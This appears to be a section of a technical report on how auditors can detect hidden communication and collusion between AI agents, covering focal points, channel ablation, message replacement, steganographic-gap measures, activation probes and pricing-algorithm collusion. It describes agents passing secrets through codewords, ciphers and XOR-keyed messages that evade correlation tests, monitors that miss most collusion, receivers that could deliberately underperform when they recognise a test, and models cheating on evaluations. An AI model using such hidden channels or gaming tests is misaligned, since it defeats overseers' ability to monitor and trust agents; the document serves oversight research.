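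Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions and about 50 participants. The questions came with three different instructions:

- **Pick:** choose any option.
- **Guess:** guess what a partner will choose.
- **Coordinate:** try to choose the same option as a partner.

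The models answered each question 90 times under each instruction, with the options in three different orders. If m_j of the n answers name option j, two answers picked at random match with probability Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)]. Aharon and colleagues multiply this by m, the number of options, so that random choice always scores about 1. With five options, perfect agreement scores 5.

| City and instruction | People | Llama models (70B) | Qwen models (72B) |
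|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more when they were trying to than when they had no reason to, while the models agreed only slightly more. Most of the models' agreement therefore probably came from shared habits rather than reasoning about a partner. Models also agreed more within a family than across families. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions that involved a partner.

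The models' focal points were sometimes odd. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly picked 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime in the list. Given four American states and Ontario, people trying to match a partner favoured Florida, but the models nearly always chose whichever option came first. More reasoning didn't help, and models that reasoned at length often ended up choosing the first option on a randomly ordered list. An auditor therefore can't rule out a focal point just because an option doesn't look obvious to a person.

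To test whether position explains the agreement, an auditor can show each agent the options in a different order. If both agents were choosing the first option, they will stop matching. A stronger test is to draw one agent's choice at random and tell only that agent what it is. A focal point can't help the other agent guess a random choice, so with five options they will match only 20% of the time unless information about the choice reaches the other agent.

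### Permitted signals

In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate to play cards of each colour in ascending order. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. A player may spend a token to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand.

Hanabi players infer more from a hint than its literal content. In an example from *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020), the 1s of some colours have already been played, and a player learns that their leftmost card is a 2. The player will usually assume that they can play it, even though the hint didn't include its colour, because a teammate would otherwise have had little reason to use a token on that hint. An auditor who counted only the literal content of hints would expect the team to make many more mistakes than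 it does.

Partners can also agree on an arbitrary code. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) describes conventions in which a hint about some colour means that the card in a particular position is playable. For example, a hint about red could mean "play your leftmost card", whatever colour that card is.

Whether such play uses a hidden channel depends on what the overseer knows and allows. The inference about the 2 is normal play that anyone who knows the game can follow. The red code is a hidden channel if the overseer allows hints only for their ordinary meaning, or doesn't know that the code exists. If the rules let partners agree on any code, the red code is permitted communication, and the auditor must include it when calculating how well the team should do. The same distinction applies at work, where one agent may label a file "urgent" and another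 may reasonably infer that the file contains a serious bug. The label becomes a hidden channel if the agents have secretly agreed that "urgent" means a client's bid is above a million dollars.

An auditor can test for arbitrary codes by changing the labels. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) points out that Hanabi remains the same game if its colours are swapped. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes training in which one of two players sees the colours randomly swapped, with a new swap each game. A hint about red may then reach the other player as a hint about blue, so a code based on red stops working. Agents trained this way tended to use numbers instead. One player hinted at the number of a playable card, and the other often played it without knowing its colour. Swapping colours does not disrupt conventions based on numbers.

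Agents don't always share a convention, even when they are copies of each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simple game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can set a light on or off without losing points, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which deducts 5 points. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, and either player can also opt out for a small reward. If the players share a convention for the light, they can earn the full 10 points. Otherwise they do best to remove the wall and earn 5.

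Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean a cat, so it coordinated well with copies of itself. But in one game with GPT-5.2, its partner took "on" to mean a dog. Each model had called its own interpretation natural or usual. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. Without this instruction, GPT-5.2, playing as Alice, removed the wall in about 75% of trials. With it, GPT-5.2 did so in only about 5% and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. An auditor who suspects that an innocent shared convention explains a high score should therefore check that separate copies of the same model share one.

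### Public feedback

Agents can also adapt to each other through information that everyone receives. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten agents that each guessed a number from 0 to 50. The guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They exchanged no messages, couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know how many agents were in the group.

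The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. If the target is 253 and ten agents each guess 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If they all move up to 26, the total is 260, which is too high. They could succeed if three guessed 26 and the other seven stayed at 25, but identical programs that keep halving the range can't split up this way. Those programs succeed only when the target is divisible by the number of agents. For groups of ten, that is about one target in ten if all targets are equally likely.

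Riedl used three sets of instructions. One described only the game and a halving strategy, another added a personality for each agent, and a third also told the agents to consider what others might do. In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each set and found no significant difference in success rate between the sets. Riedl then repeated the experiment with other models.

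| Model | Game only | With personalities | With personalities and attention to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Three of the four models did far better than identical halving programs would. A group can outperform such programs if its members respond differently to the same feedback, either because their replies vary by chance or because they have different personalities. An auditor who used the identical programs as a baseline would see far more success than expected, even though the agents had sent no messages.

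Statistical tests for links between agents can produce the same false positive. Riedl measured how much two agents' current guesses jointly predicted their next guesses beyond what either agent's guess predicted alone. About 32% of the GPT-4.1 groups scored significantly higher than shuffled data at the 5% level. The share was lowest, at 18%, in groups told to consider others, but these were the only groups to show a significant effect when Riedl divided the guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the behaviour of the halving programs. The results therefore depend on how the data are analysed, and none of these tests can distinguish a hidden message from a shared reaction to public feedback.

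To test the role of feedback, an auditor can compare the suspected agents with agents from other runs that received the same sequence of feedback. If the suspected agents are no better coordinated than agents drawn from different runs, the feedback is enough to explain the excess. Sellers can likewise keep prices high by reacting to each other's public prices. Public feedback can also carry a hidden signal. An agent could make a very high guess to turn "too low" into "too high", sending the others up to one bit per round. An auditor has to decide whether that use of the feedback is permitted before setting the limit.

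### Better individual skill

A team can improve because its members have improved individually. Suppose two agents work on separate parts of a job that succeeds only if both agents do. If each agent succeeds half the time and their failures are independent, they succeed together 25% of the time. If each then improves to 70%, joint success rises to 49%. An auditor who tested the improved agents against the old 25% baseline and saw 49 successes in 100 runs would get a p-value below one in a million, even though the agents had never communicated.

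Baselines can become outdated quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that AI time horizons on a set of mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks.

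At that rate, the time horizon roughly triples in six months. How much this raises the success rate depends on the task. If each doubling of the time horizon multiplied the odds of success by 1.7, an agent that had succeeded half the time would succeed about 70% of the time after six months. A pair of the newer agents could then succeed about twice as often as the 25% baseline without any hidden communication.

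The auditor should therefore measure individual success again whenever the model, its tools or its time budget changes. If the new individual scores account for the joint score, there is no excess to explain. Greater skill can't help an agent guess a secret drawn at random, so the limit for a planted secret stays valid as agents improve.

### Shared data and faulty scoring

Agents may act alike because they use the same information. Two bidding agents that buy the same cost forecast will raise and lower their bids together, and two research agents may repeat the same obscure error because both found it on the same web page. To test this explanation, an auditor can randomly alter the forecast for one agent and leave the other's unchanged. If the second agent's bids still follow the first agent's altered forecast, shared data can't explain the match.

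A scoring error can produce excess successes without any coordination, for example when agents exploit the same weakness in a test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which a review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating. If two agents separately discover that a test accepts an empty file, both will seem to have solved the task.

Using a language model to grade the work can also introduce error. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models, then compared the results with the correct answers. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the grader's own company. In a team of related models, two reviewers and their grader could all miss the same bug, and the team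 would receive a perfect score. Checking a sample of the work against known answers would reveal the problem.

### Why random private inputs exclude a common cause

A random private input rules out most of these explanations, because nothing in the agents' shared past can depend on it. By the earlier formula with λ, an agent that receives no information about the input acts the same way whatever the input is.

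When the two copies that favor the number 7 only had to match, they succeeded 64% of the time without communicating. Now suppose the auditor draws a number from 1 to 10 at random, shows it to one copy and asks the other to guess it. The guesser still says 7 in 80% of runs, but the secret is equally likely to be any of the ten numbers, so the guesser is right exactly 10% of the time. The draw has to be truly random. If the auditor asked a third copy of the model to choose the secret, it would usually be 7, and the guesser would again be right at least 64% of the time.

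Success at ordinary work offers no such protection, because the task can affect both agents. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each agent succeeds on every easy task and fails on every hard one. Each agent then succeeds on 50% of tasks. If their results were independent, both would succeed on 25% of tasks, but here both succeed on 50%. Task difficulty is a common cause of their results, and an auditor who doesn't know which tasks are easy could mistake its effect for communication.

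Planting a secret doesn't rule out permitted signals or public feedback as explanations, since information about the secret can travel by those routes. It doesn't rule out scoring errors either. The table lists what to expect from each innocent cause and how an auditor can distinguish it from a hidden channel.

| Innocent cause | What it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training or prompt | Copies in separate sessions agree just as often | Pair answers from separate sessions that used the same prompt |
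| Shared data | Actions change together when the data change | Alter one agent's data at random and see whether the other agent responds |
| Focal point | Agents agree on an obvious option or a position in a list | Draw one agent's choice at random; show each agent a different order |
| Permitted signal | Success depends on allowed moves or messages | Include those signals in the limit; swap labels to break arbitrary codes |
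| Public feedback | Agents adjust after the same announcements | Compare them with agents from other runs that received the same feedback |
| Better individual skill | Agents also score higher when working alone | Repeat the individual tests with the current models and tools |
| Task difficulty | Agents succeed and fail on the same tasks, even in separate sessions | Compare results task by task with those of isolated agents |
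| Faulty scoring | The excess shrinks when the scoring method changes | Check the work against known answers and look for shortcuts in the test |

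## Confirming a channel by cutting or altering it

An auditor who has ruled out every innocent cause they can think of may still have missed one. Cutting or altering the suspected channel gives stronger evidence than unexplained success alone because it tests the channel directly. If the agents succeed because information travels along a particular route, closing that route should lower their score.

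The auditor can toss a coin each round to decide whether the route is open. Neither the agents' shared training nor the difficulty of the task can depend on the toss, so both have the same average effect in open and closed rounds. Any difference in success beyond chance must therefore come from closing the route. This comparison works even when nobody can calculate the no-communication limit, and it shows where the information travels.

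### Closing routes one at a time

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every route by which one agent's output could reach another. For coding agents, this includes messages, shared files, package caches, the issue tracker and the timing of requests to a shared server.
2. Fix the tasks, models, instructions, time limits and computing budget for the whole experiment.
3. In each round, choose at random which route to close or scramble, and include rounds with every route open.
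4. Compare the joint scores, counting errors and time-outs as failures.

The random order keeps changing conditions, such as a server that slows down in the afternoon, from producing the difference.

Suppose two agents succeed in 184 of 400 rounds with a shared folder open and in 124 of 400 with it closed, or 46% and 31%. Over all 800 rounds they succeed 38.5% of the time. If closing the folder made no difference, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be

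√[0.385 × 0.615 × (1/400 + 1/400)] = 0.0344.

The observed drop of 0.15 is about 4.4 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a drop this large about once in 150,000 such experiments, so the result would remain convincing even if the auditor had tested ten routes and corrected for it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 0.08 to 0.22.

With 400 rounds in each condition, the auditor has about a 90% chance of detecting a true drop of this size at a threshold of 0.001. To detect a drop from 36% to 31%, the auditor would need about 3,400 rounds in each.

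Closing one route at a time can miss a channel if the agents use more than one. Suppose they pass the same information through both the folder and the wording of their messages. Closing either route alone leaves the score at 46%, and only closing both lowers it to 31%. The auditor should therefore include rounds with every route closed, then reopen the routes one at a time to see which restores the score. Agents that remember earlier rounds may also switch routes when they find one closed, so they should start each round with no memory of earlier ones.

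### Side effects that imitate a channel

Closing a route can lower the score even if the agents never used it to communicate. Suppose closing the folder slows each agent's tools and lowers each agent's success rate from 68% to 56%. If a round succeeds only when both agents do, and their failures are independent, joint success falls from 46% to 31%. The slower tools would explain the entire drop in the example above.

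The auditor can check for this by giving each agent similar work to do alone, with the route open in some rounds and closed in others. If the individual scores fall too, at least part of the joint drop has nothing to do with the partner. Other controls deal with particular side effects:

| Side effect of closing a route | How it lowers the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Lost task information | The folder also held the specification | Give each agent a private copy of the specification in every round |
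| Slower tools | Agents run out of time while they retry a connection | Add the same delay to the open rounds |
| Error messages | An agent tries to repair the connection instead of working | Connect each agent to a working private folder |
| Lost permitted help | Agents used the route to divide up the work properly | Keep a fixed set of approved status codes and block everything else |
| Unfamiliar input | A model handles a blank message badly | Deliver an ordinary message from another round |

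The last problem is well known from research on agents that learn to communicate during training. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that removing a channel from trained agents can make them fail even if the messages contained nothing useful, because neural networks are sensitive to inputs unlike those they trained on.

Scrambling the messages avoids this problem, as the random numbers did in the games of Buscemi and colleagues. If the score falls to 31% with scrambled messages, the agents needed the messages' content. If it stays at 46% and falls only when there are no messages, they needed a message of some kind but not its content.

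Scrambled messages can also mislead. An agent that reads "the login bug is fixed" in a message from another round may skip a bug that is still there, and the agents may then score lower than isolated agents do. This can't happen with a planted secret, because a receiver that gets a message about another round's secret is as likely to be right as one that guesses blindly.

### Messages that correlate with a secret but change nothing

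An agent's messages may closely match its private information even when the other agent ignores them, so Lowe and colleagues measure sending and receiving separately. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour compared with a blank one.

They measure signaling by speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

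SC = Σ p(a,m) · log [p(a,m) / (p(a) · p(m))].

The sum runs over all combinations of messages and actions, and the probabilities come from watching many games. The proposed measure of listening, the causal influence of communication, uses the same formula with the *other* agent's action, but its probabilities come from an intervention. The experimenter holds one game fixed, changes the message and records how the other agent's choice changes.

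Lowe and colleagues tested whether one could occur without the other by training pairs of small neural networks to play games in which each player's reward depends on both players' actions. They drew new rewards at random every round and showed them to both players. Each player then sent one symbol to the other, and both acted at the same time. The table shows speaker consistency after training for games with two, four and eight actions per player.

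| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols delivered instead of real ones | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Under normal training, the symbols correlated substantially with the sender's next action, whereas randomly chosen symbols scored 0.02 or less on the same measure. But the correlation was just as strong when no real symbol had ever reached the other player, so the players could not have developed it to communicate. They also earned about the same rewards in both cases. When Lowe and colleagues changed the symbols in 1,000 test games, the measure of the symbols' causal effect stayed within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the two-action games and in over 99% of the eight-action games.

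The correlation arose because the same internal layers fed both the action and the message, and training had organised those layers around the intended action. Even an untrained message output therefore reflected the action. Using separate networks for the action and the message removed nearly all of the correlation. The players also had little reason to listen, because they could predict each other's actions about as well from the rewards alone.

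This experiment used far simpler networks, but large language models also produce their messages and actions with shared layers, so a similar correlation could appear in them. An auditor who found this correlation in the logs would have evidence of a possible sender but not of a receiver. The 2020 review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* likewise treats causal influence as the test of whether agents really communicate.

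Positive listening is a fairly weak criterion, as *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) notes. *Emergent Language* (2024) weakens it further by including messages that an agent processes and then disregards. An auditor needs the narrower meaning, which excludes such messages, because a hidden channel must affect what the receiver does.

### Replacing one message

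The causal measure can be adapted into a precise test for language-model agents. The auditor saves the receiver's full state when a message arrives, including its instructions, conversation, memory and files. They then run the receiver from that point many times with the original message and many times with a replacement. Only the message differs, so any difference in behaviour beyond random variation must come from the message.

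Suppose the receiver opens a particular file in 90% of runs with the original message and in 10% with the replacement. If the two messages are equally likely, the message carries 1 − h(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, of information about whether the receiver opens that file, where h is the binary entropy function used in Fano's inequality.

What the auditor learns from replacing a message depends on the replacement. Replacing a progress report with nonsense will change the receiver's behaviour even if the report hid nothing, because the receiver loses information it needs. It is better to run the sender again with a different secret and everything else unchanged, then use the message it produces. In the network-security game of Dineen and colleagues, the auditor could tell the provider's agent that connection 2 was malicious instead of connection 3, then deliver the new message to a saved copy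 of the customer's agent. If the customer's agent now blocks connection 2, the message carried the secret, even if it looks harmless.

This test can find a code that doesn't show up in correlations between messages and actions. Suppose two agents share a list of random bits, one for each round, and the sender transmits its secret bit XORed with that round's listed bit. Over many rounds, a message of 0 comes before each of the receiver's actions equally often, so messages and actions appear unrelated. But if the auditor keeps everything else in one round fixed and changes the message from 0 to 1, the receiver decodes the opposite secret and changes its action.

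Lowe and colleagues describe a similar failure that doesn't involve a code. A player that always makes the best reply to a truthful message may still choose each action equally often after every message, because the best reply also depends on that round's rewards. Averaging over rounds then hides the fact that the player relies on the message in every round.

Nobody can try every possible sentence, so Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling messages the sender might plausibly have sent. They also suggest following the receiver's behaviour for some time, because a message may affect an action many steps later. Replacing a single message can still miss a channel if the sender has repeated the secret elsewhere, in which case the auditor has to replace all the sender's messages in the round.

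### What a message is worth to its receiver and to an outsider

Permitted messages are supposed to influence their receivers, so if replacing a message changes what the receiver does, the auditor still has to find out whether the effect comes from content that anyone could read. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing the suspected receiver with a "Sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any private code.

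The auditor gives both readers the same test question, with and without the message. Let U be the best average score a reader can achieve. The message's value to a reader is

I = U(with the message) − U(without it).

The steganographic gap is the difference between its value to the receiver and its value to the Sentinel:

Δ = I_receiver − I_Sentinel.

Dividing the gap by I_receiver gives the normalised gap, the share of the message's value that only the receiver can use. Suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 25% to 85%, a gain of 60 points, and the Sentinel's from 25% to 31%, a gain of 6 points. The gap is then 54 points, and the normalised gap is 54/60, or 0.9.

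Unlike Cachin's theory, this method doesn't require a model of what innocent messages look like, which is its main appeal. It can detect a perfectly disguised message as long as the message helps the receiver with the test question.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that write reasoning for their own later use, so each model was both sender and receiver. In one experiment, the models tracked whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips. The researchers trained one model to reason normally and another to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A third could write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails.

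| Model that wrote the reasoning | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.01 |

In the top row, the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 points and the Sentinel's by only about 4. The gap was much smaller when the Sentinel had half the code. It also shrank when the researchers made the Sentinel reason for longer, because it deciphered the codewords more often.

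A gap can also appear because a weak Sentinel misses something that the sender stated openly, so Anwar and colleagues recommend using several Sentinels. But a Sentinel can be too similar to the receiver, which makes another copy of the receiver a poor choice. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, the gaps were smaller with other GPT-4.1 models as Sentinels than with GPT-5 models, perhaps because the GPT-4.1 models could partly read the cipher.

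A gap of zero doesn't rule out a hidden channel either. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then used its summaries to decide whether to approve them. In the training data, all Welsh applicants were accepted and all English ones were rejected. The model learned to describe Welsh applicants positively and English ones negatively, without naming their nationality. The model and the Sentinel each predicted the decision correctly from the summaries 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues reasonably conclude that the tone was not a secret code. But if separate agents had carried out the two steps and the overseer had forbidden the use of nationality, the tone could still be a hidden channel, because it would let nationality affect the decision without the overseer's knowledge.

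The auditor also needs messages they can replay, a safe place to observe the receiver's response, and a test question that depends on the hidden content. The method misses information that the receiver saves for later, and a receiver that recognises the test could deliberately do badly. The experiments are evidence that the measure responds to known codes, but they don't establish how well it would find an unknown code between two real agents.

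### Evidence from inside the models

Another approach is to look for signs of collusion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that gives each agent a suspicion score based on its activations. They tested it on NARCBench, a set of tasks in which two of four agents have instructions to collude.

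The researchers trained the probe on 50 committee scenarios in which the colluders tried to steer a vote, then applied it to unfamiliar tasks without retraining. The Transfer tasks included sabotaging code reviews, manipulating share prices and slanting news. In the Stego task, one blackjack player counted cards and passed the count to a partner through ordinary table talk.

Rose and colleagues compared five ways of turning the four agents' data into a single verdict:

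- **Peak suspicion** uses the highest score.
- **Deception split** subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- **Asymmetry probe** combines the average score, the split and two measures of how spread out the scores are.
- **Sorted concatenation** gives a classifier all four agents' activations, in order of suspicion.
- **Activation alignment** measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other.

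The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On new committee scenarios, every method had an AUROC of at least 0.91 with all four models. Each cell below gives the Transfer AUROC, then the Stego AUROC.

| Method | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
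|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak suspicion | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Deception split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Activation alignment | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

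The blackjack scores are impressive because language models that read the table talk couldn't detect the collusion without examples of the signals. The results were less reliable on the Transfer tasks, where the best method on Llama caught only 38% of the colluding runs when Rose and colleagues set the false-positive rate to 1%. They also tried the probe on agents that had no instruction to collude but sometimes approved each other's work without being able to check it. The five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and three were no better than chance.

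The probe may have learned to recognise the instruction to collude, since every colluder in the training data had that instruction and no honest agent did. These results therefore don't establish that it detects communication, or even a decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, checked this by adding agents that received the instruction and refused. A probe trained like the NARCBench one couldn't tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed.

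The decision to collude does seem to leave some trace. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions that let them choose whether to collude, then trained a probe to distinguish those that did from those that refused. The probe still scored 0.73 after the same text was removed. As a monitor, however, its best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

They also erased the pattern inside the model that the better probe detects, which reduced the success rate of collusion from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random pattern didn't reduce it. The model therefore uses something related to the pattern when it colludes. But adding the pattern to agents that had refused didn't make them collude, so the pattern alone is not enough.

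Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for groups of agents instead of suspicious individuals. For each pair of agents, they estimate how much information the two agents' hidden states (a kind of activation) share. An algorithm then divides the agents into two groups so that agents in different groups share relatively little information. If agents A and B share 0.8 bits, C and D share 0.8 bits, and every other pair shares 0.1 bits, the algorithm puts A and B in one group and C and D in the other.

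Berg and colleagues tested the method on small trained networks. It recovered the groups they had built into the task and correctly found no coalition when agents behaved alike without sharing information internally.

Berg and colleagues' measure does not test for a hidden channel because, as they acknowledge, it can't separate direct influence from a common input. In the main task, twelve agents formed three groups of four, and the researchers gave everyone in a group the same target as an input. Agents in a group could therefore have related hidden states without sending each other anything. The language-model experiments used a single model and treated different positions in its input text as agents, so those results don't show how the method would perform on separate models.

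An auditor could get much stronger evidence from hidden states by showing a random value to only one agent and testing whether a probe can recover it from another agent's activations. If it can, the information must have reached the second agent, though the auditor would still need to show that it changed what the second agent did.

NARCBench's probes and the search for coalitions both require access to every agent's internal computations. A company that runs its own open-weight models has this access, as does a provider that monitors its own closed models. An outside auditor who can use a closed model only through its public interface lacks this access, but can still close communication routes and replace messages if they control the environment in which the agents run.

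## Whether high prices show that pricing algorithms communicate

Pricing is an obvious place to look for hidden channels, because sellers that secretly coordinate take money from their customers, but it is hard to infer a channel from results. Two sellers who know their costs and customers could both always charge the monopoly price without exchanging any messages. If they cared only about their combined profit, their no-communication limit would be the full monopoly profit, which they could never exceed. Prices normally stay lower because each seller wants more profit for itself. An auditor therefore has to ask whether sellers that pursue their own profit could keep prices this high without communicating.

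### The competitive and monopoly benchmarks

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated market that later researchers reused. Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make, and customers can buy either product or neither.

The competitive benchmark, which economists call the Bertrand-Nash equilibrium, is the pair of prices at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. Here both prices are 1.47, which is above cost because some customers will pay extra for the product they prefer. The monopoly benchmark, about 1.92, is the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit. The profits below are for 100 potential customers.

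| Prices in one round | Profit |
|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.29 each |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.75 each |
| One cuts to 1.66, the other stays at 1.92 | About 41.2 for the one that cut, 20.0 for the other |

The profit-gain index places the observed average profit π between the competitive profit π_N and the monopoly profit π_M:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

Sellers that earn an average profit of 28 each have a profit gain of (28 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or about 50%, where 0% is full competition and 100% is full monopoly.

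The index's accuracy depends on the auditor's estimate of costs. If the product actually costs 1.2 to make, the competitive price rises to about 1.65. An auditor who still assumed a cost of 1 would calculate a profit gain of 58% for two sellers that were competing as hard as they could.

### How a price war can replace messages

In a single round, a seller facing a price of 1.92 does best to undercut it, because 41.2 is more than 33.75. Repetition changes this. Suppose each seller charges 1.92 as long as both have always done so, and 1.47 forever after anyone cuts. A cut then gains about 7.4 once and loses about 11.5 in every later round. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value to a seller of earning 1 in the next round instead of now. The cut doesn't pay if

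7.4 ≤ 11.5 · δ / (1 − δ),

which is true whenever δ is at least 0.39. A seller that cares even moderately about the future will keep its price high.

The sellers can collude tacitly using only each other's past prices, which are public. This can produce a profit gain of 100% with no hidden channel. The two sellers still have to arrive at compatible strategies, which they might do through shared training, a focal point or trial and error.

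### When sellers cannot see each other's prices

High profits require communication in some markets but not in others, and Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) give examples of both. The most useful result for an auditor is in *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), where Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna proved that sellers in some markets can earn more by communicating than they could in any equilibrium without communication. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no seller can gain by changing only its own strategy.

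They assume that:

- each seller sees its own sales but not its rival's prices or sales
- sales are so noisy that a seller can't tell much about its rival's price from its own sales
- the two sellers' sales rise and fall together when their prices are alike, and much less so when one has secretly cut its price
- messages are free and nobody can verify them.

A simplified example shows why a limit exists. Two sellers each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 104 per round if both charge the high price and 100 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 108 and the other earns 96. The competitive profit is 100 and the monopoly profit is 104. Suppose δ is 0.8 and a rival's price cut changes the probability of any sales result by at most η = 3 percentage points.

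1. In an equilibrium without messages, neither seller can gain by switching to the low price in every round.
2. If the rival never noticed, the switch would gain 4 in each round in which the seller would otherwise have charged the high price.
3. The rival can react only to its own sales. By round t it has seen t − 1 sales results, so the switch changes the probability of any reaction by at most (t − 1) · η. A seller's profit never varies by more than 12 (from 96 to 108), so the expected loss in round t is at most 12 · (t − 1) · η.
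4. Averaging over all rounds, with each round weighted δ times as much as the one before, gives a loss of at most 12 · η · δ / (1 − δ) = 12 × 0.03 × 4 = 1.44.
5. The gain can't exceed this loss, so each seller charges the high price at most 1.44/4 = 36% of the time, using the same weights. Average profit is then at most 101.44, a profit gain of 36%.

Now suppose the sellers can communicate. After each round, both report whether their sales were above or below their usual level. They keep the high price as long as the reports agree, and charge the low price forever once the reports disagree. Suppose the reports disagree in 5% of rounds when neither seller cuts its price, but in 50% of rounds after a secret cut, because the two sellers' sales no longer move together. With the same weights, the sellers average about 103.3, a profit gain of 83%. A seller that cuts its price once can expect only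 about 102.9. Lying doesn't help a seller that has kept its price high, since its own sales are the best guide to what its rival will report. The sellers need to communicate because they can detect cheating much better by comparing their sales than from either seller's sales alone, which give almost no evidence of it.

An auditor could use this limit to infer communication from a profit gain of 83%, but only if the auditor knew the sellers' costs, the demand for their products, how noisy their sales are and how much they value future profits, and was sure that the sellers couldn't see each other's prices. Online, sellers often can. Calvano and colleagues note that Amazon's software interface lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product.

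The limit also weakens quickly as sellers become more patient. If δ is 0.9 in the example, the highest profit gain without messages rises from 36% to 81%, and at 0.95 the limit no longer rules out full monopoly profit. Sellers that set prices monthly and discount future profit by 5% a year have a δ of about 0.996. For them, the limit would be below the monopoly profit only if a rival's price cut changed the probability of any sales result by less than about 0.14 percentage points. The method is therefore much better suited to sellers that expect their rivalry to end soon than to established firms. A more refined calculation might lower the limit somewhat.

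Another weakness of Awaya and Krishna's limit is that it applies only to sellers that couldn't gain by cutting their prices, whereas the 25% limit for guessing a planted secret holds for any strategy. Two badly designed programs that always charged the high price would earn 104 each, above Awaya and Krishna's limit, without communicating. The auditor therefore has to find out how real pricing algorithms arrive at high prices.

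### What simple learning algorithms do

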